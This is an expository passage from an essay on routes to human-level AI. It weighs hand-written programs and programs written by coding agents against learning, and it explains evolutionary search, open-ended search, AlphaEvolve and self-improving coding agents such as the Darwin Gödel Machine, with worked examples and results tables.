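Even if people cannot articulate their knowledge, they might write a program that does the task in another way. Past attempts are part of the evidence on whether this works. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers build in what they know about a task because this helps in the short run, but that computation then becomes much cheaper and a general method that can use more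 of it overtakes their methods.

Sutton gives chess as one case, recounting that the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, looking ahead through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. In Go, programs based on human knowledge stayed far below the best players for decades. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined looking ahead with neural networks that had learned from human games and from games against itself. In speech recognition, researchers of the 1970s built in facts about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, but their methods lost to statistical ones that used more computation and less of this knowledge. Neural networks trained on large collections of recordings later did better still.

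This argument against direct programming generalizes from past cases to future ones, and some of the cases support it better than others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was largely hand-written. People programmed both the procedure for looking ahead and the main rules for judging a position. They did not have to put into words everything a grandmaster sees, because examining about 200 million positions a second compensated for the missing knowledge. So chess is a counterexample to the third premise if "what cannot be articulated" means the expert's own knowledge. Go and speech recognition support the premise better, because there the decisive knowledge came from training.

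The generalisation also depends on which cases are chosen. Games have exact rules and a clear score, and speech recognition has plenty of recordings with known transcripts. People still write compilers and tax software mostly as explicit rules, because they can specify what those programs should do. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that learning tends to overtake hand-written knowledge at tasks where people can score the results but cannot explain how to produce them. Human-level AI would have to do many such tasks, so even the narrower claim is evidence against relying on direct programming alone.

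The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that learning systems contain a great deal of human design. His main example is the convolutional neural network, then the usual kind for labelling images. People designed it to apply the same small detector everywhere in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately that a cat can appear in the left or the right half. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure for each problem, and in his view they put knowledge into the system in another form when they label the images. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without people.

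Brooks also thinks people have built in too little. One network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour under varying light.

These objections are correct about where the labour goes, but they do not show that people could write the rest. A convolutional network with random numbers in place of its learned parameters would still apply its detectors everywhere in an image, but it would label hardly anything correctly. People also need to build in less than they did when Brooks wrote. In 2020 researchers at Google reported that the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, could match or beat convolutional networks at labelling images, although it has much less built in about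 pictures. It needed up to 300 million training images.

Brooks's remaining objections are about how much data, computation and power neural networks need. A child may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions. Only very large companies can afford the computation, chips are improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts where a brain uses 20. These would be reasons to look for something better than brute force. But companies have so far been willing to pay, and none of these objections makes perception any easier to write by hand.

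The best reading of the exchange seems to come from a commenter under Brooks's essay. In computer vision, learned detectors for edges and textures turned out to be better than the ones researchers had designed by hand. But building in some general constraints still helps, provided they exclude only wrong solutions. The commenter expects the best systems always to combine learning with built-in constraints. Another commenter adds that the brain is not blank at birth either, since its structure evolved over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, people can write part of an intelligent system, but mostly the part that makes learning easier.

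### Programs that language models write

All of this assumes that the programmers are human. Since 2025, programming has become much cheaper because of coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code with little supervision. This could revive the idea of writing an explicit program for intelligence.

AI models can now write code very quickly. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. In July 2026 its creator, Sumner (2026), described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved it to the language Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once. He expected that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for mistakes. At the peak, the copies produced about 1,300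 lines a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but he also reports that the company's own coding tool has run on the new version since June.

Claude translated an average of about 16 million binary digits of the old program a day over the 11 days, assuming 40 characters a line. At that rate, Turing's 10<sup>9</sup> digits would take about two months and the genome's 6.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> about thirteen months. But the old program already specified in every detail what Bun should do, and a test suite with a million checks showed where the new version differed. For human-level intelligence, nobody has a working program to translate or a test suite that would identify one. The port is very good evidence that labour is no longer the main obstacle, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can say what the program should contain.

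Experiments in which a model has to work out the content are more informative. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write game-playing programs with no neural network in them. For the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, Codex first wrote code to locate the ball and calculate where it would land. This version scored 387 points, then stopped scoring because the ball kept following the same path without hitting any bricks. Codex examined a recording and added a rule to shift the paddle's aim after a long time without points, which raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and a few more adjustments raised it to 864, the maximum.

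Weng then let the agent work unattended on 57 Atari games, with two forms of input and three attempts at each. The median program did about as well as networks trained with PPO, a standard method that uses gradient descent to adjust a network to win more reward. This result counts only the better form of input for each game, which favors the programs. After about 10 million steps of play, the median scores for the two forms were 0.81 and 0.59, where 1 matches a human baseline, while two versions of PPO reached roughly 0.88 and 0.92. The comparison also leaves out the computation that Codex used.

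In *AutoHarness* (2026), a fairly small Google model wrote Python programs for 16 one-player text games and revised each program up to 256 times based on its results. The finished programs ran without a language model, at almost no cost, and earned a slightly higher average reward than GPT-5.2 did when it chose every move itself on a high reasoning setting. However, the programs scored higher than GPT-5.2 in only three of the games and lower in five.

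*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used 20 unpublished games because language models may have seen Atari games and their solutions in training. Four of the strongest language models received each game's source code, but not the test levels, and wrote Python programs to play it, with up to three rounds of corrections. For comparison, Lehmann trained a small neural network on the levels that the models could see.

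| Task | Explicit program | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, median score | 0.83 | 0.80 and 0.98 (two versions of PPO) |
| 16 one-player text games, average reward | 0.870 | 0.844 (GPT-5.2, high reasoning) |
| New levels of 20 unpublished games | 97–100% solved | at most 11% solved |

Lehmann warns that the last row, the most striking, reflects a difference in access to information more than a difference between writing and learning. The language models were given the rules of each game, while the network saw only 15 to 30 starting positions and had to infer the rest. When he also trained the network on the test levels, it solved 90 per cent of them, so it was capable of playing. The result does show that a language model can usually write a program that acts well in a small world once somebody has written down that world's rules.

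### Where the written programs fail

Weng thinks that people gave up on rule-based systems mainly because the rules were hard to maintain. A new rule would fix one case and break another, until nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents can rerun every old test after each change, so they can maintain rules that people could not. This would help with the clashes between rules that troubled Cyc's staff. Weng acknowledges that this approach has limits. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with long routes and few rewards, the best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed list of 86 moves. He also cannot imagine an agent writing a program with no neural network that would do well on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs.

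A neural network's parameters can also be written instead of learned, and several groups tried this in 2026. Their experiments help to separate the form a system takes from where its content comes from. Claude's networks in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) beat networks at an early stage of PPO training in four of five simple control tasks. When Lehmann's four models could design their own networks, they solved 68 to 90 per cent of the new levels, fewer than with Python. Exactly zero was the value of 93 per cent of the parameters, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. He concludes that these were ordinary programs in the form of a network.

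In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) come close to directly testing the premise about articulation. They had Claude write the parameters of small transformers, without any training, for 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication and for four tasks of judging English text. The strongest version of Claude scored 100 per cent on new examples in all 26 attempts at the first 13 tasks, often by putting a textbook algorithm into the network. For example, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a block of three units subtracts the smaller from the larger, and the network repeats this 1,000 times.

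The language tasks have no textbook algorithm, and the results were much cruder. To decide whether a film review is favourable, the best network looks for 1,515 word patterns and reverses the positive ones that follow a word like "not". This network and those for two of the other tasks do clearly better than always giving the most common answer, but the network for detecting paraphrases does worse. Mehta and colleagues also tested whether a fresh session could rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words. It could do so for all the networks in the first group, and the rebuilt language networks lost only 1.4 percentage points on average. So Claude could fully explain what it had written, but its language networks only roughly approximated its own skill.

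Claude can detect a paraphrase when shown two sentences, but it could not turn that ability into explicit rules, which looks like tacit knowledge in a machine. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation. To write a parameter without running the network on data, the author must name what the parameter means, so written networks contain only what the language model can state. The comparison with people is loose, because these were small networks and short projects, and better models may well write better networks. But a machine author does not automatically get round the premise about articulation.

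### Whether such code is hand-written

Direct programming, as defined here, requires people to write the rules, so a program written by Claude or Codex does not qualify. The details of such programs, however, came from different sources in different cases. In the Bun port, people had already supplied nearly all of them in the old program and its tests. In Lehmann's games, a person wrote the rules and the language model supplied the strategy. For Breakout, Codex supplied the geometry but settled many details, such as how far to move ahead of a fast ball, by trying versions and keeping what scored better. Codex was therefore searching as well as writing, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does both with a whole population of programs.

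A person can check and correct such a program line by line, no matter who wrote it. Lenat and Marcus valued this in explicit knowledge.

Who writes a program matters to the question of which route leads to human-level AI. Codex and Claude can write programs because gradient descent adjusted their parameters on an enormous amount of human text and code. If a later model wrote a human-level system as explicit rules, that would disprove the claim that such a program is too complex for anyone to write. But the program would be a product of automated AI research, written by a learned system that might already be close to human level.

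## How evolutionary search works and what it needs

Evolutionary search requires a way to score programs, but people don't have to specify what goes into them. Turing described the idea in 1948 as a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Its speed varies by problem, from very fast to slower than blind guessing.

### The algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm usually has seven steps:

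1. Choose a representation, the form in which the computer stores every candidate. It could be a string of zeros and ones, a list of a network's parameters or the text of a program.
2. Create an initial population, normally at random.
3. Run the fitness function on each candidate to get its score.
4. Select parents, with a preference for high scorers.
5. Recombine some of them, by joining part of one parent to part of another.
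6. Mutate the offspring, by making small random changes.
7. Score the offspring, keep the best candidates as the next generation, and go back to step 4 until a candidate is good enough or the money runs out.

Many versions of evolutionary search leave out part of the process. In *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, Lehre and Oliveto (2017) analyse one that has no recombination and picks parents at random, so it selects only by keeping the best of the parents and offspring. They measure running time by the number of candidates scored.

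### Finding a 100-bit string

The simplest version has one parent and one child. Suppose the computer has to find a particular string of 100 binary digits, or bits, and the score is the number of correct bits. It starts with a random string, which will have about 50 bits right. It then copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as high. About 37 per cent of copies have no flipped bits, another 37 per cent have one, and 18 per cent have two.

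If *m* of the *n* bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is roughly *m*/(*en*), where *e* ≈ 2.718. The search therefore waits about *en*/*m* trials for such a copy. That is five trials when 50 bits are wrong, but about 270 when only one is. Adding up the waits gives

*en* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≈ *en* ln *n*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 bits this leading term is 2.718 × 100 × 4.605, or about 1,250 trials. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, worked out the smaller terms as well. The full formula, which also appears in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), lowers the answer to about 1,070. Blind guessing would need about 2<sup>100</sup> trials, or 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion guesses a second, that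 would take 40 trillion years.

If only the score changes, so that the complete target gets 1 and every other string gets 0, a string with 99 correct bits scores no better than one with none, and the search moves at random. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derive the exact expected number of trials, which for long strings is about 1.58 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. This is worse than guessing because the 37 per cent of copies with no flipped bits are wasted.

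Doerr and Kelley also study a score that counts completed blocks from left to right. With ten blocks of ten bits, a block adds nothing to the score until all ten of its bits are right, but the search can keep each finished block while it works on the next. A score can also lead the search away from the target. In a trap, each wrong bit adds a point, and only the complete target scores higher than the string in which every bit is wrong, so the search moves steadily towards that string. It can then escape only by flipping all 100 bits at once.

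| What the score rewards | Expected trials for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Each correct bit | about 1,070 |
| Each completed block of ten, from left to right | about 200,000 |
| Only the complete target | about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Each wrong bit, with the complete target best of all | about 10<sup>200</sup> |

All four cases have the same number of possible strings and use the same algorithm. They differ in their fitness landscape, which is how the score changes as a candidate is altered. Evolution's power therefore depends on whether small changes often bring small gains, and the number of possible candidates is a poor guide to how long a search will take.

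The first row makes evolution look more useful than it is, because its fitness function already contains the answer. Nobody has a target string for intelligence, so a realistic fitness function has to test what a candidate does. Partial progress toward intelligence may not earn a proportionate score on such a test.

A larger population would not help much with the 100-bit problem. According to *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011), no algorithm that relies on mutation alone at this rate can improve on the leading term in the number of trials for long strings. Recombination can help much more when different candidates have solved different parts of a problem. Hwang and colleagues cite a problem where the number of trials grows exponentially with the problem's size for the one-parent search, but only as a fixed power of the size for an algorithm with recombination.

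### Evolution strategies

The parameters of a neural network are decimal numbers, and a slight change to one of them usually alters the network's behaviour only slightly. Evolution strategies are search methods that take advantage of this. The version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a single list of parameters, θ. In each round the computer makes *n* copies of θ, adds random noise to every parameter of every copy, lets each copy attempt the task, and uses all the scores to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

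estimated gradient = (1/(*n*σ)) × [*F*(θ + σε<sub>1</sub>)ε<sub>1</sub> + … + *F*(θ + σε<sub>*n*</sub>)ε<sub>*n*</sub>]

Here ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve for copy *i*, σ sets the size of the changes, and *F* is the score. The computer then moves θ a small step in the estimated direction. Changes that scored well get a large weight in the sum, so θ moves towards them.

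Suppose the formula is applied to a single parameter, θ, which is now 1, and the score is −(θ − 3)<sup>2</sup>, which is highest at θ = 3. Salimans and colleagues always test a change together with its opposite, so this example uses ε = 1 and ε = −1, with σ = 0.1. The two copies, 1.1 and 0.9, score −3.61 and −4.41. The estimate is (−3.61 + 4.41)/(2 × 0.1) = 4, which in this case is the exact slope. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 1 to 1.4.

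With a million parameters the estimate is much noisier, because each trial yields one score for a million simultaneous changes. Theory suggests that on general problems the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on how many independent directions the problem has. For example, feeding a network every input twice doubles its parameters but makes the task no harder. Backpropagation, which supplies the slopes for gradient descent, avoids this noise by calculating them from the network's internal workings. But it needs a score that can be traced back through those workings, while evolution strategies need only the score itself.

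Averaging over many noisy copies also blurs the landscape, which turns a sudden jump in the score into a slope. But a flat landscape stays flat when blurred, so the search still needs some copies to score better than others. On several Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly altered networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this by changing how the network rescales its inputs, which made its behaviour more sensitive to small differences in the picture.

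### What a search for general intelligence would need

A search can find a system as capable as a person only if its representation can express one. This is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Clune (2019) points out in *AI-GAs* that recurrent neural networks, whose outputs feed back into them, can in principle carry out any computation, and the same is true of ordinary programming languages. But a representation this flexible also contains an enormous number of useless candidates.

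Variation must often preserve what already works. If a parent has 90 of its 100 bits correct and each bit has a 1 per cent chance of mutating, about 40 per cent of its copies keep all 90. At 10 per cent, only about one copy in 13,000 does. The representation also matters, because deleting a single bracket can stop a program from running at all, while a small change to one parameter rarely ruins a network. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, a paper on self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer, says that evolutionary algorithms tend to lose some of the robustness of natural organisms and produce solutions of limited complexity.

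The fitness function must reward intermediate steps as well as the final result. Clune repeats an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine someone trying to breed human intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium would get the same score, and so would every descendant until one had roughly the mind of a child. Before that point, the test would be as uninformative as the score that rewards only the complete string.

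Finally, the search needs enough evaluations, and a thorough test makes each one slow. If it takes an hour to find out how well a candidate learns, testing a million candidates takes 114 years on one machine, or a day on about 42,000. A quicker test allows more trials, but it is also more likely to reward a trick that has little to do with intelligence. Nobody knows how many trials would be enough, and the main evidence is how much search natural evolution took.

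### Deception and novelty search

In a deceptive landscape, steps in the wrong direction raise the score. For example, a robot in a maze might be scored on how close it ends up to an exit that is just behind a wall. The best early candidates drive into the dead end beside the wall. The way out leads away from the exit at first, so the search discards any robot that starts along it. A robot that drives into the dead end is a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all those similar to it but worse than some very different one.

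Clune thinks any score for an ambitious goal is likely to be deceptive. His example is the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar and would not have come from rewarding engineers for devices that heat food faster. Such examples show that indirect work sometimes succeeds where direct work would not, but people choose them with hindsight. Computer chips, by contrast, became far more powerful through decades of direct work on making them smaller and faster.

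Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal, as a way to deal with deception. The computer describes what each candidate did in a few numbers, such as the robot's final position, and gives the highest scores to candidates whose numbers differ most from those of earlier ones. Once several robots have visited the dead end, going there again gets a low score, and the search spreads out until a robot reaches the exit. Lehman and Stanley showed that novelty search can solve some problems on which a search for the goal gets stuck.

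Novelty search depends on a good choice of what counts as different. Almost unlimited sets of parameters make a robot fall over at once, so rewarding unusual parameters would be useless. Clune suggests rewarding robots in a simulated San Francisco for reaching new places, which would require them to learn to climb stairs, open doors and cross streets. But novelty search would not help find a 100-bit string when only the complete target counts, because there are 2<sup>100</sup> different strings to try. It works when there are few enough kinds of behaviour to explore and the useful ones are among them.

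Clune doubts that novelty alone is enough, because natural selection also makes organisms compete within each niche. He and his colleagues developed quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate in each niche, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. If an altered copy of one candidate does better in another niche than the current best there, it replaces that candidate. A niche where designs have stopped improving can therefore advance by using a design that evolved in a different one.

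### Open-ended search and AI-generating algorithms

Open-ended search keeps producing new problems along with new solutions. It has no agreed definition, but Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) list several in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, including a process in which complexity can increase indefinitely and one that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation to new kinds of challenge. They regard building a system as open-ended as natural evolution as an unsolved problem, and they find no accepted way to measure open-endedness. Without a measure, researchers cannot easily tell whether a new system is closer to that goal than the last one.

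Clune makes open-ended search part of a plan for reaching general intelligence. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent dozens of components, such as kinds of memory and methods of planning, and somebody eventually combines them. An AI-generating algorithm would find as many of these as possible automatically. The plan has three "pillars":

- Searching for architectures, the patterns in which a network's units connect.
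- Searching for learning algorithms. An outer process adjusts a network until it learns new tasks quickly, much as evolution produced brains that can learn.
- Generating the environments in which the systems learn, in a useful order.

The outer process can be evolutionary, but Clune notes that it can also be gradient-based. His proposal is therefore an argument for automatic search in general, and only partly for evolution.

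He considers generating environments the least understood of the three and probably the hardest. His first attempt was POET, which he and his colleagues tried on simulated obstacle courses. It starts with an easy course and a walking robot. Once the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course and discards it if it is too easy or too hard for all the current robots. Otherwise, POET copies the robot that does best on the new course, and the copy goes on learning there. Robots can also move between courses, and a newcomer sometimes does much better than a robot that had stopped improving there. But POET could only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never have produced a course that required swimming or arithmetic.

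Clune gives two main reasons for optimism. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as Sutton also argues, and evolution on Earth shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence. But evolution doesn't show that researchers can find a version of that process efficient enough to run, which Clune calls an open question. He also doesn't know what score an environment generator should maximise. He hopes to avoid having to define intelligence because "we will know it when we see it". Researchers would then inspect only the finished products instead of testing every candidate, which is less work, but the search would still need some way to favour environments where intelligence is an advantage. In 2019 Clune thought his route was more likely than the manual one to reach general intelligence first, though with high uncertainty.

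In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) make the stronger claim that increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if a system keeps exploring without end, because it eventually learns all it can from any fixed dataset or simulator. But by "increasingly general intelligence" they mean a system that keeps improving, so the need for endless new material follows almost directly from the definition. Human-level AI is a fixed standard, and a system could reach it with a very large but finite amount of experience, as every human adult does.

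### Why nobody had evolved software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the literature and concluded that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He counts a program as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

One of his examples is AI Programmer, a 2017 system by Becker and Gottschlich that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". He also quotes a critical review that found evolved programs contained at most two nested loops. He considers the results that researchers had advertised as matching human work to be optimisations of existing designs.

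Yampolskiy considers several explanations, including incompetent researchers, bad fitness functions and even a mistake in Darwin's theory. He settles on computational complexity, meaning that the search would take far more computation than anyone has. He adds that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so that a search cannot improve a program gradually.

A search can succeed even when the set of candidates is huge and discrete. Yampolskiy points out that every additional bit doubles the number of candidates, but this is also true of the 100-bit string, which is as discrete as a program, and a search scored on the number of correct bits finds it in about a thousand trials. His comparison with the computing power of the whole biosphere doesn't prove that the search is impossible either, because it estimates how much computation one successful process used, not the minimum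 that any process would need.

The objection is partly right in principle. If the target could be anywhere and only complete success earns a point, each failure rules out a single candidate, and no method that learns only from the scores can do much better than guessing. Software can differ from this case because a thousand separate tests can give a program partial credit, although a half-finished program may still fail all of them. In Weng's Breakout experiment, each new rule raised the program's score, so at least some programs can be improved in steps that the score rewards. But a language model chose those rules, and random edits would have found them much more slowly, if at all.

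Yampolskiy's comparison with neural networks also suggests that he is describing an obstacle that might be overcome. He writes that until about 2010 one could have asked why artificial networks performed so much worse than natural ones, and that the answer turned out to be mainly a shortage of data and computation. He challenges researchers to refute him by evolving a nontrivial program, which would make little sense if he had proved it impossible. He also exempts neural networks from his conclusion and calls evolving their architectures and parameters "a strong possibility" for creating general AI.

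## What evolutionary search has produced

In 2018 Yampolskiy challenged researchers to evolve a nontrivial program from scratch, without human help. Evolutionary search has since improved programs hundreds of lines long and adjusted language models with billions of parameters. But most of these searches started from code that people had written or models that gradient descent had trained. The more of the result that was already there at the start, the less a search supports evolution as a route of its own.

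### Searches that began with little

Avida is a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it to evolve EQU, a logic function that compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they agree. They started with a hand-written program that could copy itself but do no logic, and all the variation came from random changes to the instructions. A program earned extra processing time for performing any of eight simpler functions, and the most for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations of 3,600 programs, but in none of 50 when the researchers rewarded EQU alone. The shortest EQU program they could write themselves had 19 instructions, so even a small program evolved only when people had also chosen to reward simpler functions.

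Tierra, an older system of the same kind, rewarded only survival and copying. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) reports that Tierra also began with a hand-designed program, whose descendants included parasites and then parasites of the parasites. Nobody had planned the parasites, but they were only new ways of surviving in a computer's memory.

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues used evolutionary search for a practical goal, training neural networks to play Atari games. The networks started with random parameters, and the game score served as the fitness function. Across 51 games, the method did better than A3C, then a leading gradient-based method, on 23 and worse on 28. Training took an hour on 720 processor cores, compared with about a day on one machine for A3C, but required roughly three times as much play. People had designed the networks,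 and the games provided frequent scores.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, came closest to starting from nothing. Each candidate was a learning algorithm with three initially empty parts, for setting up, predicting and learning. Random mutations inserted, removed or altered operations from a set of about 65 simple mathematical ones. The researchers scored each candidate by its accuracy on small tasks such as telling two kinds of picture apart. Acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup>, but the computer could score thousands of candidates a second on each processor core. The search found linear regression, then a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent, and then refinements such as adding noise to the inputs. The best algorithm classified about 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, against 82 per cent for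 a comparable hand-designed network.

Whether this meets Yampolskiy's challenge is debatable. A programmer who already knew the algorithm could type it out in well under an hour, but researchers took decades to invent its parts. The result is better evidence for a two-stage route, because evolution found a learning procedure and gradient descent then did the learning.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in place of random mutation. The user marks the parts of a program that may change, supplies a complete but possibly crude first version, and writes a function that scores the results. In each round, the system prompts a Gemini model with several earlier programs and their scores from a database. The model proposes edits, and the system runs and scores the edited program. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps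 varied candidates as well as the highest scorers, much as quality-diversity algorithms do.

Language models make far fewer useless changes than a random process would. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from its models, so it can use about 100 hours of computing time to test one candidate. FunSearch, its predecessor, used smaller models, needed millions of samples and evolved functions of only 10 to 20 lines.

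The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and a program evolved by AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Strassen's method is valuable because engineers can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger tables, which they cannot do with the previously known methods that take fewer than 49. The program began as a standard search for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 mutations, language models improved it by changing its starting values, adding noise and introducing new penalties.

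Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it for about 20 per cent. Some gains were very small. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. At Google, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. Another evolved rule speeds up a frequent calculation by 23 per cent, which shortens Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

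Both evolution and the language model contributed to these results. Novikov and colleagues compared the full system with a version that kept asking the models to improve the same initial program. This version did clearly worse on the two problems they tested, given the same amount of computation. A version with only a small language model also did clearly worse on the matrix problem. AlphaEvolve is good evidence for evolution as a component. It provides much less evidence about evolution on its own, because its mutations draw on what the models learned from human text and code.

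*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so those results do not seem to depend on a Google secret.

People also supply the fitness function, and writing it can be most of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), about speeding up calculations on encrypted data, lists expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator as the programmer's contribution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead to valid solutions. A mathematical construction is at least easy to check once someone has stated the problem. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks that need manual experiments are out of scope. There is still no suitable automatic score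 for general intelligence.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies evolutionary search to coding agents that produce their own successors. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a test. Clune is a co-author, and the work is part of his programme of AI-generating algorithms.

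The first agent consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, with a preference for high scorers that have few offspring.
2. The parent agent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
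4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and up to 200 if it is among the best. It enters the archive even if its score is poor, provided that it can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had acquired more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and made several attempts at a task before a language model chose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both, a small example of the problem of deception. Runs without an archive did worse, as did runs in which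 the first agent made all the changes.

The search improved the software around the language model without changing the model's parameters, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ability limits the whole system. When they ran the first and the best agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agents scored 19 and 59.5 per cent respectively, so the evolved software also helped a model it had not evolved with. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still performed worse than the strongest closed systems of the time.

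*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several successors. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than by the agent's own score.

The original system used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change, and this procedure suited only coding. Getting better at programming also makes an agent better at editing itself, but getting better at poetry, for example, would not. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agents edit the improvement procedure as well. They ran each version of the system five times, for 100 iterations, on two tasks at once. The agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions, which produce the scores from which a simulated four-legged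 robot learns to move. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen during the search.

| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable improvement procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The same without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

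The zeros in the first column exaggerate the progress, because the first agent scored zero only for not giving its answers in the required format. The advantage over the version that people had adapted is not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that the search can do this adaptation itself, but not that it does it better than people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They used evolved improvement procedures from these runs, without further changes, to produce agents that grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 iterations these procedures produced much better graders, while the original procedure's median gain was zero. This is evidence that the search found some general ways to improve an agent, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. But people still chose the tasks and the tests, the language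 models did not change, and in the main experiments the rule for picking parents was fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) applies the method to optimisers, programs that look for the input that gives a function its best value. The search starts from a simple but complete project, which already contains a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm for the network to steer, and the code for training and testing them. Yu, Gong and colleagues claim to evolve optimisers "from zero", though AutoML-Zero's empty programs were much nearer to zero. Two agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro edit the project, and one of them can also rewrite the instructions for both. The search takes 100 steps, and the system scores every new version after a short training run.

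Yu and colleagues report a "performance leap" of 121.7, 114.7 and 104.3 per cent over the best existing optimisers on three kinds of problem. It is unclear whether these percentages are gains or ratios of the new score to the old. Scores on the first kind of problem cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 121.7 per cent would require the best existing optimiser to have scored about 0.45 or less. If the percentages are ratios, the gains are about 22, 15 and 4 per cent.

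### Training language models by evolution strategies

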